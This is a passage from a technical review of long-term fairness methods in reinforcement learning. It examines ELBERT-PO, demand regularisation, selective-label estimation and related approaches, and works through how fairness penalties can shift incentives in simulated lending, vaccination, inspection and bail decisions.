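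Xu and colleagues criticise several earlier methods because they add up gaps in this way. One comes from *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab et al., 2023), which gives an algorithm with guaranteed limits on its total loss and total fairness violations over time. As Xu and colleagues present it, that method adds up the squared gaps, so a gap of zero adds nothing to the total.

Adding up the gaps also gives people different weights depending on when they apply. Each red applicant in round 1 accounts for a hundredth of the group's approval rate in that round, while the lone red applicant in round 2 accounts for all of it. If the bank approved one of the 100 red applicants in round 1 and refused the one in round 2, it would still approve one red applicant in total, but the gaps would be 0.01 and 1 instead of 0 and 0. A bank minimising the sum would therefore approve the red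 applicant in round 2, as Xu and colleagues explain on the project's website. They call this unequal treatment over time temporal discrimination. Dividing the totals gives a bias of 99/101 in both cases, so the bank has no reason to prefer either applicant.

Whether 99/101 is the right answer depends on why the bank refused everyone in round 1. If it did so because most applicants were red, the total shows discrimination that the gaps in the separate rounds do not. If it had run out of money to lend, the red applicants happened to apply at a bad time, and a gap of zero in each round seems a reasonable description. The same ambiguity arises in the earlier two-year lending example, where a group seemed better served because it had lost most of its qualified applicants before the bank became strict.

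When fairness is measured by totals, a bank can also make up for unfairness to some people by favouring others. If it refuses every qualified red applicant for ten years and every qualified blue applicant for the next ten, the long-term rates can be equal, but that doesn't help the people it refused.

Discounting, which the example leaves out but the formal definition includes, also complicates the comparison. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, an approval in round 1 counts as 1 and an approval in round 2 as 0.9, so a small preference for earlier applicants returns. Discounting also reduces the weight of distant changes in demand. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, a qualified applicant who disappears 500 steps from now changes the total by less than a hundredth of a person.

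Some other methods give the policy a running total of what each group has received. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) shows that this becomes a problem over long periods, because the totals keep growing and the policy has to learn what to do for ever more possible values. The paper solves this by discounting past rounds. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the next, the total can never exceed ten times the most that a single round can add. Recent rounds then matter most, whereas the definition of Xu and colleagues gives the most weight to the earliest rounds.

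### The gradient of a ratio

Improving a policy in small steps requires estimating how each small change would affect the objective $J$. When the objective is a total reward, standard reinforcement learning methods do this using the advantage of an action, which is the expected total reward after taking that action minus the expected total reward when following the policy. Suppose a bank's expected future profit is 105 if it approves an applicant and 100 if it refuses, and its policy is to approve half of such applicants. The average is 102.5, so approving has an advantage of 2.5 and refusing has an advantage of −2.5. The program then makes approval a little more likely.

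Advantages are fairly easy to estimate for a total reward because, by the Bellman equation, the total from now on is the next reward plus the discounted total from the next state. A ratio of two totals can't be split this way, so Xu and colleagues say it was unclear how to train a policy on one. Existing methods for training under constraints didn't help, because they limit either a total or what happens at each step.

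The solution is to apply the quotient rule from calculus:

$$\nabla z_g=\frac{1}{D_g}\bigl(\nabla S_g-z_g\nabla D_g\bigr).$$

This is the trade-off between supply and demand derived earlier, applied to totals over time. Both $S_g$ and $D_g$ are ordinary totals, so the program can estimate an advantage for each in the usual way and combine the results.

For two groups, call the one with the lower long-term rate "low" and the other "high". The bias is $b=z_{\text{high}}-z_{\text{low}}$, and differentiating the penalty gives what Xu and colleagues call the fairness-aware advantage:

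$$A^{\text{fair}}=A+\frac{2\alpha b}{D_{\text{low}}}\bigl(A^S_{\text{low}}-z_{\text{low}}A^D_{\text{low}}\bigr)-\frac{2\alpha b}{D_{\text{high}}}\bigl(A^S_{\text{high}}-z_{\text{high}}A^D_{\text{high}}\bigr).$$

$A$ is the ordinary advantage, based on the bank's profit. $A^S$ and $A^D$ are the advantages for a group's supply and demand, which measure how much more an action would add to each total than the policy's usual behavior would. The factor $2\alpha b$ makes the correction stronger when the bias is large. Dividing by $D$ gives more weight to each person in a group with few qualified applicants, and $z$ is the exchange rate between demand and supply.

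#### Which changes the penalty rewards

The signs in this formula show that the penalty rewards more supply and less demand for the worse-served group, and the reverse for the better-served group.

Suppose the numbers in the earlier example, 60 approvals among 100 qualified applicants in one group and 160 among 200 in the other, are totals over time. The bias is then 0.20. If $\alpha$ is 1,000, the following changes have the same value to the program as the profits shown.

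| Change, with the other totals held fixed | Value |
|---|---|
| One more approval of a qualified applicant in the worse-served group | +4.0 |
| One fewer qualified applicant in the worse-served group | +2.4 |
| One fewer approval of a qualified applicant in the better-served group | +2.0 |
| One more qualified applicant in the better-served group | +1.6 |

Losing a qualified applicant from the worse-served group is worth 2.4 only if the bank would have refused that person. If the bank would have approved them, supply also falls, and the net effect is −1.6.

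Training on cumulative supply and demand can make harm to a borrower count in favour of a loan. In the lending example based on the model of Liu and colleagues, someone with a repayment probability of 0.6 had an average probability of 0.57 after getting a loan. The loan itself adds 0.6 to expected supply, which is worth 2.4. If the borrower's probability then stays at 0.57 for ten more applications and the bank refuses all of them, expected demand is lower by 0.3 in total, which is worth another 0.72. If the damage lasted for 20 applications, it would be worth 1.44, so the loan becomes more attractive as a way to reduce bias the longer the borrower's credit suffers.

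Any method that maximises a group's benefit rate, not just this one, must penalise the group's demand. *Optimal Nudging* (2015), which deals with maximising reward per unit of cost, restates a 1962 result by Charnes and Cooper that explains why. The policy that maximises a ratio of value to cost also maximises the value minus a fixed multiple of the cost, where the multiple is the highest achievable ratio. If the highest achievable benefit rate is 0.8, the best policy maximises supply minus 0.8 times demand.

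Two things limit the pressure to reduce demand. The bank's profit still counts, and a bank with fewer creditworthy customers usually earns less. The factor $b$ also shrinks as the gap closes, so the pressure disappears when the rates are equal. But then the penalty no longer gives the bank a reason to restore the group's lost demand.

The effect also depends on the fairness criterion. In the lending simulation, each applicant is equally likely to come from either group, whatever the bank does. Under demographic parity, the denominator is all of a group's applicants, which the bank couldn't change, so the demand term would disappear. Equalised odds has two ratios, and Xu and colleagues suggest a separate penalty for each. If the disadvantaged group has the lower approval rate in both, one penalty rewards having fewer applicants from that group who would repay, and the other rewards having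 fewer who would default. With a fixed number of applicants, reducing one increases the other, so the penalties conflict. Xu and colleagues didn't test this version.

#### More than two groups

With several groups, the bias depends only on the highest and lowest rates. A program that follows it exactly may give no weight to a group whose rate is almost the lowest, and then suddenly switch to that group. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the bias with a smooth approximation that gives every group some weight, with the most weight on groups whose rates are near the highest or lowest.

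A setting called the temperature, $\beta$, controls how closely the approximation follows the true bias. For $M$ groups, the approximation is between 0 and $2\ln M/\beta$ above the true bias. With five inspection sites and their $\beta$ of 20, the difference is at most 0.16. When they set $\beta$ to 1, the trained policy had a larger bias. When they set it to 100, the bias was about the same as with 20, but the reward was less stable during training.

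The policy is updated with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at once. The program runs the current policy in the simulation, adds up each group's supply and demand, estimates all the advantages and adjusts the policy. With two groups, it has to learn five sets of predictions instead of one, for the reward and for each group's supply and demand.

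### Bias and reward in the three simulations

Xu and colleagues tested their method, ELBERT-PO, on the lending, vaccination and inspection problems that Yu, Qin and colleagues had used in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*. They kept the lending problem but made the other two harder. In the vaccination problem, recovered or vaccinated people now had a 20% chance of losing their immunity in each round. The harder inspection problem is the one with 30 inspectors described earlier.

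They compared their method with three others, all of which also use PPO:

- A reward-only policy, which ignores fairness.
- A reward-penalty policy, which subtracts the bias so far from the reward at each step.
- The method of Yu and colleagues, which adjusts the advantage to discourage a large bias and any step that increases it.

Xu and colleagues object that the method of Yu and colleagues looks only one step ahead. A loan that ends in default may affect the borrower's applications for years, and those effects don't appear in the next step's bias. The method also treats the bias as a property of the current state, although it depends on everything the bank has done so far.

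| Simulation | Bias under ELBERT-PO | Bias under the other methods | Reward under ELBERT-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.02 | 0.16 for reward-only; more than 0.08 for the other two | High |
| Vaccination | 0.01 | Also 0.01 for reward-penalty; relatively large for Yu and colleagues' method | Same as reward-only and higher than the other two |
| Inspections | Lowest | Higher for all three | Highest |

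The lending figures for the other methods follow from the reductions Xu and colleagues report, which are 87.5% compared with the reward-only policy and over 75% compared with the other two. Bias in the vaccination problem is a difference in vaccinations per infection, so it can't be compared with the lending figure.

On the original versions of the vaccination and inspection problems, the methods that considered fairness differed little in bias. In the original inspection problem, even the reward-only policy had a bias of only about 0.05. Xu and colleagues concluded that these versions were too easy to test the methods properly. That is reasonable, but it means that two of the three clear results come from problems they had modified.

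They also varied $\alpha$. Larger values usually reduced the bias, though each further increase helped less, and very large values sometimes raised it again, perhaps because training became unstable. A larger $\alpha$ also increased the reward in lending, so the simulated bank could become both fairer and richer, as in some of the cases that Valdrighi and colleagues studied. It increased the reward slightly in the harder inspection problem and made no difference in the original one. In both versions of the vaccination problem it reduced the reward, so the health agency had to give up some health for equality.

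### What happened to supply and demand

Xu and colleagues also plotted each group's supply and demand during training. They describe the fall in the disadvantaged group's demand in lending as mild. But elsewhere in their appendix, they say that lower demand, together with higher supply, was one of the main ways the bias fell.

If demand fell mildly and supply rose a lot, most of the improvement usually came from supply. In a hypothetical case, a group starts with 50 approvals among 100 qualified applicants and ends with 70 among 95, so its benefit rate rises from 0.50 to 0.74. With the same 70 approvals and no fall in demand, the rate would have risen to 0.70, so the lost applicants account for only about a sixth of the increase.

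In this simulation, the bank can't affect how many people from each group apply, so the fall in the number of qualified applicants must mean that applicants became slightly less likely to repay on average.

In the vaccination problem, infections hardly changed under any of the methods, probably because the agency could vaccinate so few people. It had one dose per round. Immunity had a 20% chance of being lost each round, so it lasted five rounds on average, and the agency could keep only about five people immune through vaccination at any time. Moving doses from one group to the other made the ratio more equal but did little to control the disease.

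In the inspection problem, incidents fell at the worst-served site and rose at the best-served one. The reward is based on the total number of missed incidents across all sites, and ELBERT-PO had the highest reward, so its inspectors missed the fewest incidents overall. The shift between sites therefore did more than make the best-served site worse off.

#### Why demand didn't collapse

These results show that a policy can greatly reduce bias without a large fall in the number of qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group. They are weaker evidence that the penalty is safe in general, because the rewards in all three simulations already favour the right kind of demand. A bank earns more when more people can repay, a health agency gets a higher reward when fewer people are ill, and an inspectorate misses fewer incidents when fewer happen. A university with a fixed number of places may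 have no such incentive. If it can fill every place anyway, it loses nothing when fewer people in a disadvantaged group qualify, and the penalty for bias could have more influence.

The results also don't show why demand fell in the lending problem. The demand term in the gradient may have pushed the policy towards loans that damaged people's credit. Or the bank may have lent to riskier people to raise supply, and some of them defaulted, as in the model of Liu and colleagues. The second explanation seems more likely to account for at least part of the fall, because demand also fell mildly under the reward-penalty policy and the method of Yu and colleagues, which don't have a separate demand term. Training the same policy without the demand term would help separate the explanations, but the experiments varied only $\alpha$ and the temperature.

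The curves show how supply and demand changed as the program improved its policy during training. Each point summarises what happened under the policy at that stage. A falling curve means that later policies led to fewer qualified applicants than earlier ones did. It doesn't show whether that number rose or fell from year to year under the final policy.

### Qualified applicants whom the bank never identifies

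The simulation decided whether each applicant would repay, including those the bank refused, and the program used these outcomes to calculate demand. A real bank finds out only whether the people it lends to repay. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the bank's decisions select which outcomes it sees.

Using only known outcomes to measure equal opportunity fails for the same reason as counting only discovered incidents in inspections. Say the bank approves 80 of 100 qualified applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in the other. If it counts only people who got a loan and repaid it, the approval rates are 80/80 and 30/30, or 100% for both groups.

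*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, May 2026) proves that bias measured this way is always zero, because the approval rate among approved people is 1 by definition.

They also show that under accuracy parity, or a criterion that requires equal qualification rates, a gap of zero among accepted people doesn't prove that the gap is zero overall. A bank could choose borrowers so that 90% repay in each group, even if the groups' overall qualification rates are far apart. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem, because measuring it requires only the numbers of applicants and approvals.

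#### Estimating the missing demand

Valdrighi and colleagues propose SELLF (selective labels in long-term fairness). It trains a second model to predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid, and fills in the missing outcomes with these predictions. The bank can then estimate the gap across all applicants.

Prediction errors can distort the estimated benefit rate by changing the estimated demand. Suppose a group has 60 qualified applicants and the bank approves 30 of them, a benefit rate of 0.50. If the model predicts that only 20 of the refused applicants would have repaid, instead of the true 30, the estimated demand is 50 and the estimated benefit rate is 30/50 = 0.60. The bank then seems fairer than it is because the model underestimated how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a program trained on such estimates might exploit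 the errors, reducing the estimated gap without reducing the real one.

To limit this, the method estimates how wrong the predictions are for refused applicants. It uses data on people whom the bank accepted at some point during training, and gives more weight to those who resemble the refused applicants. If people with a certain score make up 20% of refused applicants but only 2% of accepted ones, each accepted person with that score counts ten times. This works only if the bank has sometimes accepted people of every kind that it now refuses.

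The method therefore also discourages large differences between accepted and refused applicants, which in practice means approving some people the bank would otherwise refuse. If the estimated gap and the possible error from the predictions are each below half of a chosen limit, the true gap is below that limit with high probability. Equal opportunity requires somewhat stricter limits on both.

The extra loans strongly affect how reliable the estimates are. Valdrighi and colleagues tested this under accuracy parity. Without encouragement to lend, some accepted applicants from the disadvantaged group eventually counted more than 150 times in the estimate, so a few people could dominate it. Enough encouragement made these weights much smaller, but too much led the bank to approve too many people who would default, and the gap in accuracy grew.

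#### The comparison with the Xu method

Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF on their ten-score lending problem, described earlier, using the same kind of credit data as previous studies. A repaid loan earned the bank 0.2 and a default cost it 0.8. Each bank started with 1,000 and made 10,000 decisions. The table shows the average true gap in approval rates among qualified applicants and the bank's final balance.

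| Method | True gap | Final money |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-only (PPO) | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Yu and colleagues, using accepted applicants only | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| Xu and colleagues, using accepted applicants only | 0.30 | 1,630 |
| Yu and colleagues, with all true outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, with outright refusals | 0.05 | 1,326 |

In the last row, the bank refuses anyone whose chance of approval would be below 25%. This breaks the assumption that everyone has some chance of approval, but the gap stays small.

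SELLF reduced the gap as much as a method that knew all the true outcomes, but the bank made about 60% less profit than under the reward-only policy. After subtracting the initial 1,000, the profit was 246 with SELLF and 625 with the reward-only policy.

Valdrighi and colleagues changed the Xu method so that supply and demand included only accepted applicants. They prove that the measured bias is then always zero, so the penalty is also zero and the program simply maximises reward. The gap of 0.30 is therefore evidence that the method fails without information about refused applicants, but not that it fails when that information exists, as it did in the original experiments. Valdrighi and colleagues didn't test the method with all the true outcomes or with predicted ones, which would have been a more informative comparison.

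With its penalty switched off, the Xu method should have behaved like the reward-only policy, but its gap was 0.30 instead of 0.38. The difference probably comes from chance in training. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each method only once and ran the resulting policy ten times, so gaps that differ by this much may not reflect real differences between the methods. The drop from over 0.30 to 0.03 is much harder to attribute to chance.

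#### Equal rates without loans or bail

The same paper includes a simulation of bail decisions based on US data about reoffending. The penalty for wrongly releasing someone was nine times the reward for correctly releasing someone. Under equal opportunity, FOCOPS, a standard method for training with constraints, reduced the gap to zero by releasing nobody, and the version of SELLF with outright refusals did so by releasing almost nobody. Valdrighi and colleagues note that denying everyone bail might not be ethical. It is also the most extreme form of levelling down, although it would get a perfect score if only the gap were measured.

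In another set of lending runs, Valdrighi and colleagues trained the policies to equalise the groups' qualification rates instead of their approval rates. The gap in qualification rates started at 0.43 and averaged 0.42 under every method, including the one with access to all true outcomes. Nearly half of the Black applicants had one of the two lowest scores, and people with these scores were more likely to default than to repay. Lending to them would have lowered their scores on average, so the bank had no easy way to make the group more creditworthy.

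SELLF's gap in approval rates is small, meaning that the bank approves nearly the same share of qualified people in both groups. To do this, it must lend to many people with low scores, because some of the qualified applicants are among them. Most of these borrowers will default, which lowers their scores and could reduce the disadvantaged group's demand. Valdrighi and colleagues report the gap and the bank's money for these runs, but not how many people in each group could still repay at the end.

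#### Learning on real applicants

Xu and colleagues trained their lending policy on two million simulated applications, and Valdrighi and colleagues used 500,000. Gohar and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and is often unsuitable for real situations. A bank that learned by trial and error on real customers would make many bad decisions, and some borrowers would default on loans it had approved partly to gather information.

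Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that training a policy by using it on people may not be feasible when the consequences are serious, and they plan to adapt their method to historical records. This would avoid experimenting on new applicants. But the records contain outcomes only for people the bank accepted, so they have none for any kind of applicant it always refused.

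## Ways to bring the level of demand into the objective

A penalty for bias gives a lender no reason to maintain the number of qualified applicants in a disadvantaged group. In an appendix to their paper, Xu and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which is to put that number into the training objective. This is demand regularisation. (In machine learning, a regularisation term is an extra term that steers training away from unwanted solutions.)

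If group 1 is the disadvantaged group, the program maximises

$$J^{\text{reg}}(\pi)=R(\pi)-\alpha\,b(\pi)^2+\zeta\,D_1(\pi).$$

The first two terms are the total reward and the penalty for bias, as before. $D_1$ is group 1's cumulative demand, and the weight $\zeta$ sets how much that demand matters. If the reward is profit in dollars and $\zeta$ is 3, the new term makes one more qualified applicant from group 1 count as much as $3 of profit.

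The new term is easy to train on. Demand is a plain total over time, so its gradient doesn't need the quotient rule that the benefit rate needs. The program already estimates the demand advantage $A^D_1$ and only has to add a multiple of it to the fairness-aware advantage:

$$A^{\text{reg}}=A^{\text{fair}}+\zeta A^D_1.$$

The rest of the training procedure stays the same. Xu and colleagues derive this formula but report no experiment with it, so its effect on profit, bias and training stability is unknown.

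### How large the weight has to be

The penalty for bias rewards lower demand in the worse-served group, so a small $\zeta$ weakens that reward without reversing it. In the fairness-aware advantage, the penalty multiplies the worse-served group's demand advantage by $-2\alpha b z_{\text{low}}/D_{\text{low}}$. With the extra term, the multiplier becomes

$$\zeta-\frac{2\alpha b\,z_{\text{low}}}{D_{\text{low}}},$$

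which is positive only if

$$\zeta>\frac{2\alpha b\,z_{\text{low}}}{D_{\text{low}}}.$$

This condition follows from Xu and colleagues' gradient, though they don't state it. In the earlier example, the bias coefficient $\alpha$ is 1,000, the gap is 0.20, and the worse-served group has a benefit rate of 0.60 and a demand of 100. The threshold is then 2 × 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.60 / 100 = 2.4. Losing a qualified applicant whom the bank would have refused still improves the objective by 1.4 if $\zeta$ is 1, but worsens it by 0.6 if $\zeta$ is 3.

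This calculation holds supply and profit fixed, so it applies to people the bank would refuse. Leaving profit aside, an extra qualified applicant whom the bank would approve with probability $p$ changes the objective by about $4p-2.4+\zeta$. If the applicant has a 30% chance of approval, the change is positive when $\zeta$ exceeds 1.2. If the chance is above the group's current rate of 60%, the change is positive even if $\zeta$ is zero. When $\zeta$ exceeds the threshold of 2.4, the change is positive for every qualified applicant, including those with no chance of a loan.

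The threshold also changes during training. If the gap narrows to 0.05 and the group's rate rises to 0.75, the threshold drops to 0.75. If demand halves while the gap and the rate stay the same, the threshold doubles to 4.8, so a weight that was large enough can become too small just as the group is losing qualified applicants. The threshold is also proportional to $\alpha$, so a weight that works in one problem may not work in another. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 200,000 in their lending experiment, which would make the threshold 480 with the other numbers in the example.

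One advantage of a fixed weight over the penalty is that it still applies after the gap has closed, so the bank has a reason to rebuild a pool that has shrunk.

Passing the threshold removes the reward for shrinking demand, but the bank may still make loans that shrink demand as a side effect. The earlier loan to a borrower with a repayment probability of 0.6 had a total value of 3.12 to the program, even though it lowered the group's later demand by an expected 0.3 applicants. A weight of $\zeta = 3$ subtracts 0.9, leaving a value of 2.22, so the loan still looks attractive. Profit aside, $\zeta$ would have to exceed 10.4 to discourage it. The formula can't determine whether the bank should refuse someone who will probably repay.

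### When demand means infections or incidents

If demand is harmful, the objective contains $-\zeta D$ instead of $+\zeta D$. Xu and colleagues write out only the version with the plus sign, although they mention infections as a kind of demand that should not grow too large.

Which group the demand term covers matters more than its sign. Fewer infections in the worse-served community already reduce the bias penalty, so subtracting a term for that community's infections only strengthens an existing incentive. In the better-served community, extra infections lower the ratio and narrow the gap, which also reduces the bias penalty. The term therefore has to cover the better-served community too, and its weight must exceed $2\alpha b z_{\text{high}}/D_{\text{high}}$ if nothing else in the objective discourages infections.

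In the earlier vaccination example, community A had 10 infections and received 2.0 doses per infection, while community B received 1.0, so the bias was 1.0. If $\alpha$ is 10, each extra infection in A lowers the penalty by about 2 × 10 × 1.0 × 2.0 / 10 = 4. A health agency's ordinary reward for keeping people well offsets some of this gain. Subtracting a large enough multiple of total infections across both communities from the objective would offset the rest.

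### What rewarding demand can encourage

A reward for demand can lead a bank to attract applicants it doesn't intend to approve. In the earlier example, the bank approves 60 of 100 qualified applicants in one group and has a rate of 0.80 in the other. If an advertising campaign brings in 100 more qualified applicants from the first group and the bank refuses them all, the group's rate drops to 0.30 and the gap grows to 0.50. The penalty for bias rises from 40 to 250, but with $\zeta = 3$ the reward for demand rises by 300. Apart from the cost of the advertisements, the objective improves by 90, although the bank has made no extra loans. The people it refused have wasted their time, and the credit checks may have lowered their scores.

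Under demographic parity this is even easier, because demand is all applicants and the bank doesn't have to find qualified ones.

Rewarding demand can also prolong customers' need for loans. A customer who takes out ten one-year loans counts ten times, one who takes out a single ten-year loan counts once, and one who saves enough to stop borrowing no longer counts. A lender with a large $\zeta$ would therefore have a reason to prefer the ten short loans. A qualified applicant who applies four times before getting a loan adds four to demand, so making people reapply would look like growth. Counting each person once a year would remove much of this distortion.

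None of these problems could arise in the lending simulation of Xu and colleagues, where the bank can't affect how many people apply.

### Floors and ceilings on demand

Another option is to set a limit, so that a lender might have to keep a group's demand above a floor, or a health agency keep infections below a ceiling. Reinforcement learning has standard methods for maximising one total while keeping another within bounds. These methods work for demand, which is a sum over time, but they don't work directly for the gap between two benefit rates.

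(A fixed minimum rate is an exception. The requirement that $S/D$ be at least 0.8 is the same as requiring $S-0.8D$ to be at least zero, which is a sum. But this version charges the bank 0.8 for each qualified applicant, so it needs a floor on demand beside it.)

A common way to enforce a floor is to adjust the weight automatically. The weight starts at zero, rises in proportion to the shortfall when demand is below the floor, and falls back towards zero when demand is above it. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, called dual ascent, to set the weights on several fairness objectives. With the paper's step size of 0.1 and a floor of 95, the weight would rise by 1 at each update if demand stayed at 85, and would pass the threshold of 2.4 after three updates.

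A floor weakens the incentive to attract applicants and then refuse them. In the advertising example, demand is already at 100, so with a floor of 95 the weight on demand would settle at zero. The campaign would then only increase the penalty for bias.

A group can meet a floor on total demand even if its demand collapses in later years. For example, a group with 130 qualified applicants in each of the first five years and 50 in each of the next five meets a ten-year floor of 900. Discounting makes this problem worse by giving later years less weight. Separate floors for each year would catch the decline, and each would still apply to a plain sum.

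#### Who sets the limit

Choosing the floor is partly a political decision. A lender that chooses its own floor has a reason to set it low, and if it also decides who counts as qualified, it can meet the floor by loosening that definition. A regulator has less reason to be lenient but knows less about the lender's applicants. Rateike and colleagues, whose method also requires someone to choose a target, recommend consulting social scientists and economists and involving the affected communities.

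A floor set at last year's demand may be unattainable. In the earlier example where refused applicants lost 50 points, the number of qualified applicants fell from 190 to 185.5 even if the bank lent to everyone, so no lending policy considered there could have met a floor of 190. A floor of 176, the number left by a bank interested only in profit, would have been attainable and would still have ruled out refusing everyone. Estimating that number requires a model of what would have happened under another policy. A recession could also make last year's demand unattainable, because demand may fall for reasons outside the lender's control.

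### Rewarding improvement in people's circumstances

Some methods use an objective that rewards, instead of demand, a measure that tends to fall when borrowers get into trouble. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average gain in credit score, as long as the bank gives up no more than a fixed amount of profit. They prove that the best policy is a score cutoff. The bank lends until the group's average gain reaches its maximum or the bank has given up the most profit allowed, whichever comes first.

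In the earlier group of 300 applicants, 100 each have repayment probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If a default costs the bank ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank loses an average of 1.2 on each loan even to applicants at 0.8, so a profit-seeking bank refuses everyone. With an allowance of 120, the bank lends to all 100 people at 0.8, and the group's mean score rises by 10 points. With an allowance of 60, it lends to 50 of them, and the mean rises by 5. In both cases, it doesn't lend to people whose scores would probably fall.

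This objective doesn't compare groups, so it can't improve just because the other group did worse. It responds directly to loans that damage credit, but only if the bank has a good model of how loans change scores. It also tracks an average, which can rise when people leave. If the 100 applicants at 0.5 gave up on the bank, the average repayment probability of those remaining would rise from 0.63 to 0.70, while the number of qualified applicants would fall from 190 to 140. The model keeps the population fixed, so this can't happen in it.

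Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, compare improvement between groups. They add up each person's expected gain in qualification over the whole process and penalise the difference between the groups' averages. Because gains add up over time, ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate them. The designer chooses how to score each gain, and in the paper's experiments the scoring reflects the idea that moving from beginner to intermediate takes less effort than moving from advanced to expert.

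Lear and Zhang tested two versions on a simulated bank, with repayment probabilities based on two sets of real loan records. Both produced smaller differences in gains than three earlier methods. The simpler version earned about as much profit as the others. The second, which also gives similar chances of a loan to people who would benefit equally from one, usually earned less.

Lear and Zhang's comparison would detect a decline in one group's creditworthiness if the other's stayed the same, but not an equal decline in both. If both groups lose 20 points, the difference in gains is zero. Equal gains also preserve an existing gap. If mean scores start at 600 and 700 and both rise by 20, the groups remain 100 points apart. Lear and Zhang therefore offer an extension that treats the starting gap as if it had arisen in an earlier round, so the group that starts behind has to gain more. In their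 tests, this brought the groups' score distributions closer together than the earlier methods did.

Their paper also splits the difference in gains between the groups into three parts, which could help with setting a floor: the immediate effect of the bank's decisions, the delayed effect through people's changed scores, and the difference that would arise if the bank refused everyone. Training reduced the immediate effect more than the delayed one, which is discouraging if the concern is lasting damage to borrowers' credit.

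### Wealth and applications in the Eutopia simulator

Palit and colleagues built a lending simulator with 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Starting wealth is based on the Adult dataset, in which men are better off. People apply more often when their group is wealthier and when the bank has recently approved members of that group. A person who repays a loan becomes wealthier.

The researchers trained the bank with objectives based either on each group's mean wealth or on its approval rate among creditworthy applicants. For each measure, they tried maximising the two groups' total, maximising the lower figure, and penalising the gap between the groups. The table gives averages over ten runs for a learning method that accounts for how applicants respond.

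| Objective, in addition to profit | Total profit (millions) | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Smaller gap in approval rates among creditworthy applicants | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Higher total of the groups' mean wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 |
| Higher mean wealth in the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 |
| Smaller gap in mean wealth | 4.91 | 47 |

Penalising the wealth gap nearly eliminated it and kept about two thirds of the maximum profit. The two objectives that maximised wealth overshot equality, with women gaining roughly seven times as much as men under one and roughly ten times as much under the other.

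Penalising the gap in approval rates did little for women. The bank soon reduced the gap to about 0.01, after which the penalty had almost no effect and the bank behaved much like one that sought only profit. Men filed about four times as many applications and received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received at least one loan in an episode, a fixed stretch of simulated time, peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. Palit and colleagues write that the bank maintained equal approval rates "on a shrinking pool of applicants".

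This simulation clearly shows a benefit rate staying equal while the disadvantaged group's demand collapses. Equal opportunity didn't prevent the collapse, but there is little sign that it caused the collapse, since the bank with no fairness objective ended with a slightly larger wealth gap. Demand falls only because women stop applying. This differs from overlending, because loans in the simulation can't make anyone less creditworthy. Each person's chance of default stays fixed, and a default doesn't change the borrower's wealth.

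That assumption favours objectives based on wealth. In practice, default often makes borrowers poorer, so lending widely to close a wealth gap carries a risk that the simulator leaves out. A wealth gap can also close because both groups stagnate or because the richer one loses money. A bank using such an objective would need to know its customers' wealth, including that of people who no longer apply.

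The share of all women who got a loan revealed the problem. Its denominator is the whole group, so women who give up applying still count. A lender could estimate this share for its area from census data without predicting who would repay.

### Matching the criterion to the reason people leave

Zhang and colleagues' work on retention also describes how to find a suitable fairness criterion when people leave for several reasons at once. The method starts from a model of how decisions affect arrivals and departures. It then selects, from the pairs of cutoffs under which both groups' sizes stabilize, the pair that brings the ratio of those sizes closest to the ratio of arrivals.

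Zhang and colleagues tried this in a simulation where both arrivals and departures depended on the decisions. The groups' shares were unbalanced at the start, even when the decisions were close to the ideal ones, because the method is based only on the groups' eventual stable sizes. They also acknowledge that a decision-maker often won't know what drives people to leave.

The method detects when one group shrinks relative to the other, but not when both shrink together. With 40 arrivals from group A and 60 from group B in each round, a retention rate of 0.9 sustains 400 and 600 people, and a rate of 0.5 sustains 80 and 120. The ratio is the same in both cases, so the method rates them equally. An easy improvement would be to choose the pair with the largest total among those with the right ratio.

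### Choosing the long-run state

Rateike and colleagues let a policymaker set a target for the long-run population, then search for a lending policy that meets it. They divide people into a few score categories and write down the probability of moving from each category to every other under a given policy. If people can eventually get from any category to any other, and the movements don't follow a fixed cycle, the share of people in each category settles at a value that doesn't depend on where the population started. The policymaker's target applies to these final shares.

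In the main test, the target was the highest profit with a gap of at most 0.01 between groups in approval rates among people who would repay. The test used credit-score data in four categories, and the policy led populations with very different starting scores to the same final state.

This approach distinguishes measures with a temporary effect from those with a permanent one. Suppose that each year 10% of a group's unqualified members become qualified and 20% of its qualified members stop being qualified. The qualification rate settles at one third. If a one-off subsidy lifts the rate to 60%, it falls to 52% after one year, 46% after two and eventually back to one third. Halving the yearly loss from 20% to 10% makes the rate settle at 50%.

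Rateike and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. A one-off change to people's scores made one population's path fair from the seventh step onwards, but pushed another further from fairness, which it then took longer to reach. The change did not alter the final state of either population. Advising refused applicants on how to improve their prospects did, and it raised the approval rate among people likely to repay from about 81% to 94%. A temporary subsidy can still be worthwhile for the people who get it, particularly while a slower policy takes effect.

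The target determines whether this method would detect falling demand. A target of equal approval rates alone would allow a final state in which few people qualify, but a policymaker could add a minimum qualification rate. Departures are harder to handle because the model keeps each group's share of the population constant.

The policymaker also has to know the probabilities of moving between categories, and those probabilities have to stay the same. When Rateike and colleagues estimated them from simulated past records, the final gap was 0.070, above the permitted 0.01. Updating the estimates during the first ten steps of use reduced the gap to 0.010.

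The table compares what each objective would pick up.

| Objective | Members become less creditworthy | Members stop applying | Both groups decline equally | What the decision-maker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or floor for the number of qualified applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes | How decisions affect who applies and who would repay |
| Largest gain in mean score | Yes | No | Yes, if scores fall | How loans change scores |
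| Equal gains in qualification | Yes, unless the other group loses as much | No | No | How decisions change qualifications in each group |
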